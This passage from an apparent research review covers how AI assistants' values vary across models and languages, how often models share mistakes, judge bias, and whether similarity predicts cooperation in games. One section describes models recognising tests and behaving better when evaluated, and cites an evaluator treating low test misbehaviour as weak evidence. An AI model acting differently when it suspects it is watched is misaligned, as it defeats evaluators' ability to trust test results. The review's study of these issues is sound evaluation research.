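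The four models could still have acted differently from one another, because two agents could each keep 72% of their behaviour across languages while using completely different strategies. The 72% overstates how much stays the same, because the agents had only five tools and even unrelated sequences of actions agreed more than half the time. Mukherjee and colleagues report that correcting for this lowers the figure about fivefold. The agents' tool calls weren't carried out, so the study measured their planned actions and not how they responded to real results.

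The result also depends on the temperature. At 0.5, retention ranged from 79 to 92%, and differences between models explained 74.8% of the variation. Sarvam-M had the highest retention, but its repeated runs in the same language also agreed least. It had less consistency to lose when the language changed, so its high retention isn't good evidence that it is unusually stable across languages.

### Claude's values in real conversations

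Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) describes differences between models in 309,815 real conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample is split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

The researchers first condensed the catalogue of 3,307 values from Anthropic's earlier work into 339. Claude then labelled which of these it had expressed in each conversation. Finally, a statistical method combined values that tended to appear together into four axes:

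- deference to the user or caution about risks
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour about uncertainty or a focus on getting the task done

A model could appear warmer only because people ask it for help with more personal problems. The researchers therefore adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. After this adjustment, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations more cautious than the overall average, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations more deferential. With about 100,000 conversations per model, sampling error should be only about 0.003 standard deviations, which is far too small to explain either difference.

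The difference between the models is still small compared with the differences between conversations. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This could matter a lot over thousands of users, but it would be little help in predicting how a single budget negotiation will go.

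Claude's values also depended on the language. It expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, even after the same adjustments. In a small test of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 models, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* found that ratings of topics such as religion and abortion varied with the language. On a 0 to 100 scale, the standard deviation across languages averaged 4.2 to 6.9 points, depending on the model. If one assistant works in Hindi and the other in Russian, some of the difference between them may come from the languages.

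The main limitation is that all three models Anthropic compared were versions of Claude. Models from different developers might differ more, or in ways these axes don't capture. The axes account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and because Claude did the labelling, its own biases could have affected the results. The stress test of model specifications compared models from different developers but had no noise floor.

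### Stated and enacted values

Even if a model's answers about its values are stable, they may not match its choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence. The models also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on dilemmas posted on Reddit, with each option representing a different value. The correlation between how highly models rated the values and how often they chose them was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests, so people show this mismatch too.

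The choices were also more stable than the ratings. Across five wordings of the instructions, choices typically varied by 2.5% and questionnaire scores by 9.3%.

For every pair of models, the correlation between how often they chose each value was between 0.99 and 1.00. The stress test found wide disagreements, but both results could be right because each correlation compares only ten totals per model. Two models could choose benevolence equally often but in different dilemmas. For example, if one agent gives up budget only to colleagues and another only to strangers, they could have identical totals and still make opposite decisions whenever someone asks for help.

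A model can also give different answers about the same situation depending on how it is asked. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response offering support and financial advice. When the model compared responses in pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When the model wrote its own answer, it focused on safety and legal options.

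Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the importance of ten values to each of 17 downloadable models, with a separate ranking for each way of asking. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and forced choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The results are exploratory because software had to infer values from the free answers and often found none. They still suggest caution about using ratings to predict negotiations, where agents write their own messages.

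### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose two assistants each kill another user's job in 20% of real runs. The first recognises half of its tests and never kills a job in those, so its rate in testing is 10%. The second recognises none, so its rate is 20%. Researchers would find a 10-point difference in how the assistants treat other users, although they differ only in how well they recognise tests. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the mistake because the same gap would appear each time.

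This is a serious problem for tests of recent models. In its written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The evaluator Apollo Research therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

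In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. These signs are an imperfect measure because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

One partial check is to change how much a scenario looks like a test and see whether the gap between the models changes. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 did change when peralice added a line about a benchmark. Using real conversations, as Anthropic's study did, avoids much of the problem of scenarios looking like tests, but researchers then can't control what each model is asked to do.

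### What a comparison should report

A trustworthy comparison of the two budget assistants would specify the model versions, the software that runs them, the language, the temperature and whether reasoning was available. It would give each assistant's results for every wording and for both orders of any fixed options. It would also report how often each assistant chose the same letter after the options were swapped, and how often an indifferent assistant would do so by chance. If the aim is to predict what happens when the assistants share a budget, the test should have them allocate jobs as well as answer questions about fairness.

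A large number of runs can make a comparison seem more certain than it is. Didenko and colleagues collected between 6,338 and 11,200 answers per model at a temperature of 0. Because the models nearly always repeated their answers, each model's answers typically contained about as much information as 227 independent ones. The uncertainty in a measured difference between models should therefore reflect how much that difference varies between scenarios and wordings.

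For example, a useful report might state that A gave up budget 9 percentage points more often than B across 20 wordings, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 14 points. It might also say that A was ahead for 16 of the wordings, and that repeating the same wording typically changed either assistant's rate by 3 points. A showed signs of recognizing the test in 12% of its runs and B in 5%, and the gap was 8 points in the runs without such signs.

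## Do independently trained models make the same mistakes, and what does that predict?

One assistant can catch another's misreading of the budget cap only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Engineers faced this problem decades before language models, because some aircraft and railways run two separately written programs and compare their outputs. Around Gothenburg, railway signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. Like differential testing, comparing outputs this way misses any mistake the programs share.

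### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

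If two programs fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same input is the product of their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together once in a million. If all 27 programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong.

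Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages in total. Of the 69 programs the agents attempted, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

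Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. More than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs could outvote. But about a third of the groups still failed on some inputs. These groups averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them probably contained two programs with the same fault. Voting therefore removed most faults that only one program had, but it couldn't remove a fault that the majority shared.

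### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers can run the same kind of test on language models with multiple-choice questions, but counting how often two models agree isn't enough to show whether they make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never give the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It starts with the observed agreement:

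c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o, and the sum is over all the answer options. If we know only the models' final answers, each probability is 0 or 1, and c_obs is the share of questions on which they choose the same option.

The next step is to calculate how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If every question has k options, this is

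c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer, or simply their accuracies if we have only final answers. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. The score is then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 if the models agree as often as expected by chance, 1 if they always agree with complete confidence, and negative if they agree less often than expected by chance.

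Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. By chance, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3% of questions. If they agree on 74%, their CAPA is (0.74 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.25. Two models that are each 95% accurate would agree on 90.3% by chance. If they agree on 91%, their CAPA is about 0.07, although they give the same answer much more often than the first pair.

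CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike an earlier measure called error consistency. This matters for checking because if two assistants calculate different wrong totals for the night's jobs, comparing the totals shows that something is wrong.

A positive score doesn't mean two models have anything in common, because c_exp assumes every question is equally hard. Suppose the two 80% models are always right on the easy half of a test and right 60% of the time on the hard half, where their errors are independent. They will agree on 70.7% of the questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.15. Overlapping errors make one model less useful for checking the other, whatever the cause. But if the overlap comes from the questions, choosing a different checker won't reduce it.

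### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They applied it to existing results from two public leaderboards, covering more than 350 models in total.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
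|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Hugging Face, every pair of models agreed more than expected by chance, and on Helm 97.5% of pairs did. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

A shared developer increased the overlap in errors, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. In a statistical model of the Helm results, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. Choosing two accurate models from different companies therefore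 doesn't ensure that they will make different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with CAPA. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate models had higher CAPA scores. This is a trend in shared mistakes, which is different from models' answers converging over time. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend.

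Some apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the benchmark. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of more than 12,000 difficult questions that Goel and colleagues also used. On 160 questions, all 37 models were marked wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but for six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Seven questions are too few to explain much of the overlap among these models. But as models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which could make the best models look more alike than they are.

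All of these models are now old. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' hiring experiments included Llama 3.3 and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. The overlap between this year's models could be higher or lower.

### Errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models make the same errors when forecasting real events. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probabilities of 568 events. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

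A correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors is weak evidence for Spiro's description of them as effectively a single forecaster with some noise. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to say 30% or 70% each time. Both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though the forecasts are unrelated.

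Spiro contrasts the result with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This comparison would be more convincing if the people had forecast the same events and Spiro had calculated their errors in the same way. The average errors are better evidence of a shared weakness, because all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove this bias.

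### When one model checks another

Companies often use one model to judge another's answers, partly because human judges are slow and expensive. In the simplest version, a judge answers the question itself and marks the other model's answer as correct if the two match. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and another model on 60. They are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15, and they choose the same wrong answer on nine of those 15. The judge will mark 64 answers as correct, including nine that are wrong. It will also reject five correct answers, because it got those questions wrong itself.

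Kim and colleagues tested this on the leaderboard data. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge of this kind can't give a model credit for correctly answering a question that the judge itself gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the official answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

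A model's similarity to a judge, measured by CAPA, had an average correlation of 0.84 with the score the judge gave it. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges, so similarity accounted for 12 to 42% of the score variation that accuracy didn't explain.

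Goel and colleagues provide fairly strong evidence that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Their evidence that this favouritism could be predicted in advance is weaker, because they measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions that the judges marked. They also didn't show that similarity causes favouritism, which would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

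Goel and colleagues came closer to a real forecast when they studied weak-to-strong training, in which a smaller "teacher" model trains on a task and a larger "student" model then trains on the teacher's answers. They measured the similarity of each teacher and student beforehand and tested the trained student on separate questions, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their teachers.

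Students improved more when they and their teachers had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and improvement was −0.85. It was −0.35 after controlling for the initial gap in accuracy, which means that similarity explained about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap didn't. A likely reason is that a teacher that makes different mistakes can answer questions the student can't. After learning from the teacher, students correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher had got right but they would have got wrong even if trained on the official answers.

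### Predicting shared mistakes from unrelated answers

A person choosing a checker would like to estimate the overlap without first collecting errors on the task itself. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this with replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts. They measured how well two models' replies to the same prompt compress together, using software similar to what makes zip files. If C(x) is the compressed size of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined together, the distance is

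NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 650 bytes together, the distance is (650 − 400)/500, or 0.5. If the replies share a lot of wording or structure, the second adds little to the compressed size of the first, and the distance is smaller. Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters within each reply to estimate how much of the distance comes from length and choice of characters alone, and removed that part.

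They then compared the remaining distance with how often 38 models chose the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, correcting for wrong options that models in general tend to choose. Among pairs with similar accuracy and similar meanings in their chat replies, those whose replies compressed less well together shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.12), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. With the compression score held constant, a greater distance between the embeddings of the replies didn't predict fewer shared mistakes.

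The consistency across benchmarks suggests the relationship is real, but a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. The score had a more noticeable effect when Tieman and Markou used it to pick groups of five models. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. A group gave no answer unless at least three members agreed, so some of the avoided mistakes probably became unanswered questions.

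Like the other experiments on multiple-choice questions, this one tested models separately and compared their answers. Two agents that discussed a question could correct each other, or one could persuade the other to adopt its mistake.

### Votes and job applications

A majority vote improves accuracy less when the voters make the same mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models decided how questions on prediction markets had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was right 82.9% of the time, only one percentage point better than a single model. The models often made the same mistakes because the evidence they all relied on was incomplete or misleading.

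Shared errors can also affect people who deal with several companies. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rate CVs and who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure how many the models wrongly rejected.

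The results were different when the simulation included hiring. Each of 30 employers could hire one of 60 applicants, who had their own preferences among employers. On average, applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better when every employer used the same model. The same people received most of the offers and could choose among them, and the employers they turned down hired someone else.

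Of the language-model options, using a single model was the worst for employers trying to hire the applicants whom human raters considered best. Employers did better with a random mix of models, and better still with the latest model from each developer, because those models were more accurate even though their errors were more correlated. Low overlap in errors therefore isn't a good enough reason to choose a less accurate model.

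### When every model is wrong

All the scores above compare two models at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that for three or more models, such comparisons can't determine how often they will all be wrong on the same question, a rate Chen calls β. Many systems ask several models the same question and return one of their answers, by voting or by choosing the model that seems best suited to the question. Such a system is wrong whenever all its models are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The limit doesn't apply to agents that work out a new answer together.

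The error rates of two models and the correlation between their errors are enough to calculate how often both are wrong. With a third model, error rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all three are wrong. Suppose A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and are each wrong half the time. The table shows two ways their errors could be related. In the first, the number of models that get a question wrong is always even, and in the second it is always odd.

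| Which models are wrong | Always an even number | Always an odd number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only C | 0 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 0 |
| A and C | 1/4 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/4 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

In both columns, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, the rate expected if their errors were independent (½ × ½). The correlation between any two models' errors is therefore zero. But the three models never fail together in the first column, while in the second they do so a quarter of the time.

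The pairwise scores can't predict the result of a majority vote either. In the group that always makes an even number of errors per question, two models are wrong on 75% of questions, so the vote is right on only 25%. In the group that always makes an odd number, the vote is right on 75%. The first group does worse in a vote although its models are never all wrong on the same question, so someone who always knew which model to trust could get every answer right with it.

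Chen's paper also reported that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from the maths benchmark MATH-500. This was about 2.5 times the number predicted by a standard calculation from pairwise correlations. But in September 2026, Chen's project page *CO · FAILURE* (2026) corrected the number to zero, after an audit found grading defects in 16 of the cases and a cut-off answer in the other. For example, the grading software couldn't match any model's response to the official answer "864 inches²". A statistical test couldn't distinguish this defect from a weakness shared by every model.

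The correction doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't depend on these data. The audit also found no question that every model got wrong on the other maths benchmarks, a graduate-level science test or competitive programming. The only remaining case was one of 124 MMLU-Pro questions, and reviewers considered it ambiguous. Zero out of 330 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. We can also infer little from it about any two of the 67 models, because a question isn't counted if even one model gets it right. Someone with two budget assistants would have to count how often both are wrong on the same question.

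## Does similarity measured beforehand predict how well two models cooperate?

Potter and colleagues measured how similar two models were and then had them interact, whereas the studies of shared mistakes compared models that answered separately. Theirs is the most direct test so far of whether similarity measured beforehand predicts cooperation. They used 23 downloadable models from eight families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Of the 276 pairs, 253 were of different models and 23 were of copies of the same model. Each pair played four games that reward cooperation and did four creative tasks.

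### Comparing the insides of two models

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. We can't compare two models' lists directly, because they may have different lengths and the same position can mean different things in each model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by checking whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

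Both models first read the same texts, and the researchers record the activations of one layer in each model at the end of every text. They subtract each position's average over all the texts, which leaves only the differences between texts. Then, for every pair of texts a and b, they multiply the two lists of activations position by position and add up the results. This gives a square table for each model, with high values where two texts have similar activations. If K is the first model's table and L is the second's, then

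CKA = Σ K_ab × L_ab / √(Σ K_ab² × Σ L_ab²)

where the sums run over all pairs of texts. The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

For example, suppose each layer has only one activation. On three texts, the first model's activations are 1, 0 and −1, and the second's are 0, 1 and −1. The squared entries of each table add up to 4, and the products of matching entries add up to 1, so CKA is 1/4. If the second model's activations were 2, 0 and −2, CKA would be 1, because it ignores overall scale.

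Potter and colleagues calculated this for every pair of layers across the two models and averaged the scores. Even a model compared with itself scores below 1 under this method, because its early layers differ from its late ones. The highest score was 0.92, for Microsoft's Phi-4 with itself, and the lowest was 0.106, between two sizes of Gemma 3. The researchers also tried comparing each layer only with the most similar layer in the other model, which gives identical models a score of 1, and reached the same conclusions.

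The main texts were 1,000 samples from a collection of Wikipedia articles. None of them had anything to do with the games.

### The four games

In the word-guessing game, one model picks a secret word that starts with a given letter and gives a one-word hint, and the other model guesses the word. They play one round per letter, so the best possible score is 26. In one round, Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B guessed "midnight". When GPT-OSS-20B played with a copy of itself, it correctly guessed "mystery" from the hint "puzzle".

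In the public goods game, two players each start with $100 and decide in each of five rounds how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 30%, and the players split it equally. Each dollar a player contributes returns only 65 cents to that player, so in any single round a player ends up with more money by contributing nothing. But if both players contribute everything in every round, each finishes with $100 × 1.3⁵, or about $371, compared with $100 if neither contributes.

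In divide-a-dollar, both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than $1. Over five rounds, players who always split the dollar equally earn $2.50 each.

In the last game, the Keynesian beauty contest, both players pick a number from 0 to 100. The target is two-thirds of the average of the two numbers, and each player scores 100 minus the distance between their own number and the target. If both always pick 0, they each get the maximum of 500 points over five rounds. Even naive play can score well, since two players who always pick 50 would each get 417.

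After each round of the last three games, the players see each other's choice and the reasoning behind it.

### Separating the pair from its members

Some models are good at guessing words whoever their partner is. To separate this from the effect of similarity, Potter and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression:

Y_ij = α + β × CKA_ij + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here Y_ij is the outcome when models i and j play, u_i and v_j are the general tendencies of the two models, and ε_ij is whatever remains. The slope β is how much the outcome changes when similarity rises from 0 to 1. The equation closely resembles the one for the speed-dating study. The term β × CKA_ij is an attempt to predict the part of the outcome that is specific to the pair, and no prediction of that part worked in the speed-dating study.

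Here, similarity did have an effect. The table applies the fitted lines to the lowest and highest similarity in the data.

| Game | Least similar pair | Most similar pair | Both play ideally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing (correct guesses) | 9.0 | 14.8 | 26 |
| Public goods (final money per player) | $154 | $197 | $371 |
| Divide-a-dollar (total per player) | $1.52 | $1.87 | $2.50 |
| Beauty contest (total score per player) | 421 | 436 | 500 |

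Correct guesses rise by about 66%, public goods earnings by 27% and divide-a-dollar earnings by 24%. The rise in the beauty contest is only 4%. All four slopes are statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers measured similarity on maths problems or questions about common misconceptions instead of Wikipedia. With those texts, however, the divide-a-dollar slope was only a little over half as steep.

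The improvement in word guessing is large, and it makes sense that models with similar word associations would understand each other's hints. It is less obvious why similar activations on Wikipedia articles should make two models contribute more to a shared pot.

### Similar partners produce less variety

The creative tasks were to write a story about a girl and her dog, a biography of an imaginary historical figure and a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, and to name the best thing about going on a vacation. The two models brainstormed separately, then each received the combined ideas and wrote its own final version.

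Similar pairs produced less varied work. In ten attempts at the haiku, the fitted number of clearly different poems fell from 5.6 for the least similar pair to 2.8 for the most similar. For biographies, it fell from 8.0 to 7.0. The decline for stories could have been due to chance, although it became statistically significant when the researchers ran the models at a lower temperature. A separate model's quality ratings showed no consistent trend with similarity.

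Potter and colleagues also measured how much a partner's ideas changed what a model wrote. They calculated how much easier it was to predict the model's final text given a text it had written from its own ideas alone. In all four tasks, the two texts had more in common when the partners were similar. This is roughly what we'd expect, because a partner with the same ideas has little to add. The partner that is best at guessing from a model's hints may therefore be the worst choice for brainstorming.

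### Similar activations and similar choices

Similar models may make similar choices, which could explain their higher earnings even if activations play no role. To test this, the researchers added the absolute gap between the two players' choices to the regression as a measure of behavioural difference. They could do this only for the three games in which players choose numbers.

| Game | Similarity of activations | Gap between choices |
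|---|---|---|
| Public goods | p < .001 | p = .086 |
| Divide-a-dollar | p < .001 | p = .281 |
| Beauty contest | p = .178 | p < .001 |

In the first two games, similarity still predicted earnings, but the gap between choices was not a significant predictor. The gap's estimated effect was also small. If the gap is measured in dollars, a $50 difference in contributions to the public pot was associated with about $1.80 less per player, while moving from the least to the most similar pair was associated with $42 more.

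The gap between two players' choices is a poor summary of behaviour in these games, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against predicting interactions from behavioural divergence. Two players who each demand 60 cents of the dollar have a gap of zero and get nothing, while two who demand 60 and 40 cents have a gap of 20 cents and get the whole dollar. In the public goods game, the pair's total earnings depend on how much they contribute together, but the gap is zero whether both contribute nothing or both contribute everything.

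The control therefore rules out the explanation that similar pairs earned more just because their numbers were close together, but it doesn't show that behaviour is uninformative. A better behavioural score for divide-a-dollar would be the chance that the two models' demands add up to more than $1, which one could estimate from demands each model makes separately.

The beauty contest had the opposite result because its scoring directly penalises large gaps between the players' picks. If both players pick 20, the target is 13.3 and both score 93.3. If one picks 0 and the other picks 40, the average and target stay the same, but the players score 86.7 and 73.3. The gap therefore partly determines the score it is supposed to explain.

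A measurement taken beforehand can also miss how models change their behaviour in response to each other. In the first round of one public goods game, Llama 3.3 70B contributed $50 and Gemma 3 12B contributed $20. For the second round, Llama reasoned that Gemma would make another small contribution, and it cut its own to $25. Gemma had read that Llama was willing to contribute a lot, and it raised its contribution to $45. The gap between them shrank from $30 to $20, but Gemma was now the larger contributor.

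Choices like these are part of the interaction, so they can't replace a measurement of behaviour taken beforehand. If similar models adapt to each other better, controlling for their choices could remove some of the effect of similarity that the researchers wanted to measure. A better test would record each model's choices against the same scripted partner before the models met, then compare how well those records and the activations predicted what each pair earned.

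### From an association to a forecast

Potter and colleagues describe representational similarity as a strong predictor of interactive outcomes. Their evidence is the slope and p-value of a regression fitted to all 276 pairs. This shows an association within the sample but does not test whether similarity predicts outcomes for held-out pairs.

The slopes also don't show how widely pairs scatter around the fitted line. If we assume that each pair contributed only one data point, the published confidence intervals give a rough upper limit on how much variation similarity explains. After accounting for each model's general tendencies, that limit is about 12% of the remaining variation for word guessing, 9% for public goods, 6% for divide-a-dollar and 3% for the beauty contest. The limits would be lower for individual games, because a single game is noisier than a pair's average.

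A regression with one slope is unlikely to have badly overfitted 276 pairs. The bigger uncertainty is that the same line may not fit a new family of models. Holding out one of the eight families would test whether it does.

The p-values may also be too small. The regression has a term for each model but none for the pair. If each of a pair's four or more games was a separate data point, the regression treated them as independent evidence about similarity, even though the pair's similarity was the same in every game.

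The 23 pairings of a model with its own copy may also exaggerate the link between similarity and cooperation. They tend to have high similarity, and a copy may be good at interpreting its own hints for reasons that don't apply to two different models. To check this, the researchers added four simpler facts about each pair to a combined regression for all the games: whether the models were identical, whether they came from the same family, whether they split text into tokens in the same way, and how much they differed in size. Similarity remained significant and had the largest effect on cooperation. Identity, family and size were also significant, so they help predict cooperation even after accounting for similarity. Dropping the identical pairs would be a more direct check for someone who only cares about models from different developers.

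The four Gemma models produced the lowest score and had low similarity to most other models, so they account for much of the lower end of the scale. The slope could partly reflect something peculiar to how Gemma models interact.

Differences in ability could also explain these results, since a strong model and a weak one may have dissimilar activations and also play badly together. After controlling for the gap in the models' scores on a general knowledge test, the results for the first three games held, but the result for the beauty contest did not (p = .064).

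The published figures give little reason to think that similarity between early layers is more informative than similarity between middle or late ones. Potter and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from a shared understanding of basic word meanings, because the slopes were steepest for early layers. In word guessing, the slope was 10.5 for early layers, 4.5 for middle layers and 3.5 for late ones. But a slope is the change per unit of similarity, so it will be steeper if early-layer similarity varies over a narrower range. Dividing each slope by its standard error removes this problem and gives almost equal results, about 7.8, 7.9 and 7.6. In the beauty contest, the result is strongest for late layers.

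The study included no leading commercial models. CKA requires access to activations, which their developers rarely give to outsiders. The models it did include are now old, and some made basic errors during the games. Llama 3.2 11B picked 50 in the beauty contest when its partner picked 0, then calculated the average as 50 instead of 25. If some of the differences in "cooperation" come from mistakes like this, those differences may not generalise well to current models.

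### Matching and differing

In all four games, more similar models got better results. But making the same choice can hurt two models' results, for example when both send their jobs to the same machine. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions to test situations where matching choices help and situations where they hurt.

In one study, 16 models, all now old, and 301 people were asked to name an item from each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. In the first condition, they could give any valid answer. In the second, the instructions promised a reward for giving the same answer as another participant, and in the third, a reward for giving a different one. People were matched with people and models with models. The people could earn an extra dollar, while the models received only the instructions. Each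 person took part in one condition, and each model answered every question 50 times in each of the three.

The outcome is the agreement rate, the chance that two randomly chosen answers, one from each model, are the same. It has the same formula as observed agreement in CAPA, the score for shared mistakes. For example, if one model answers Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20%, and another gives each answer half the time, they agree in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%, of cases.

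| | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of the same model (average) | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models (average) | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Models were much better than people at matching and worse at differing. Pairing a model with a different model instead of a copy of itself lowered its success at matching from 72% to 52% but raised its success at differing from 73% to 92%.

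### Baseline and strategic similarity

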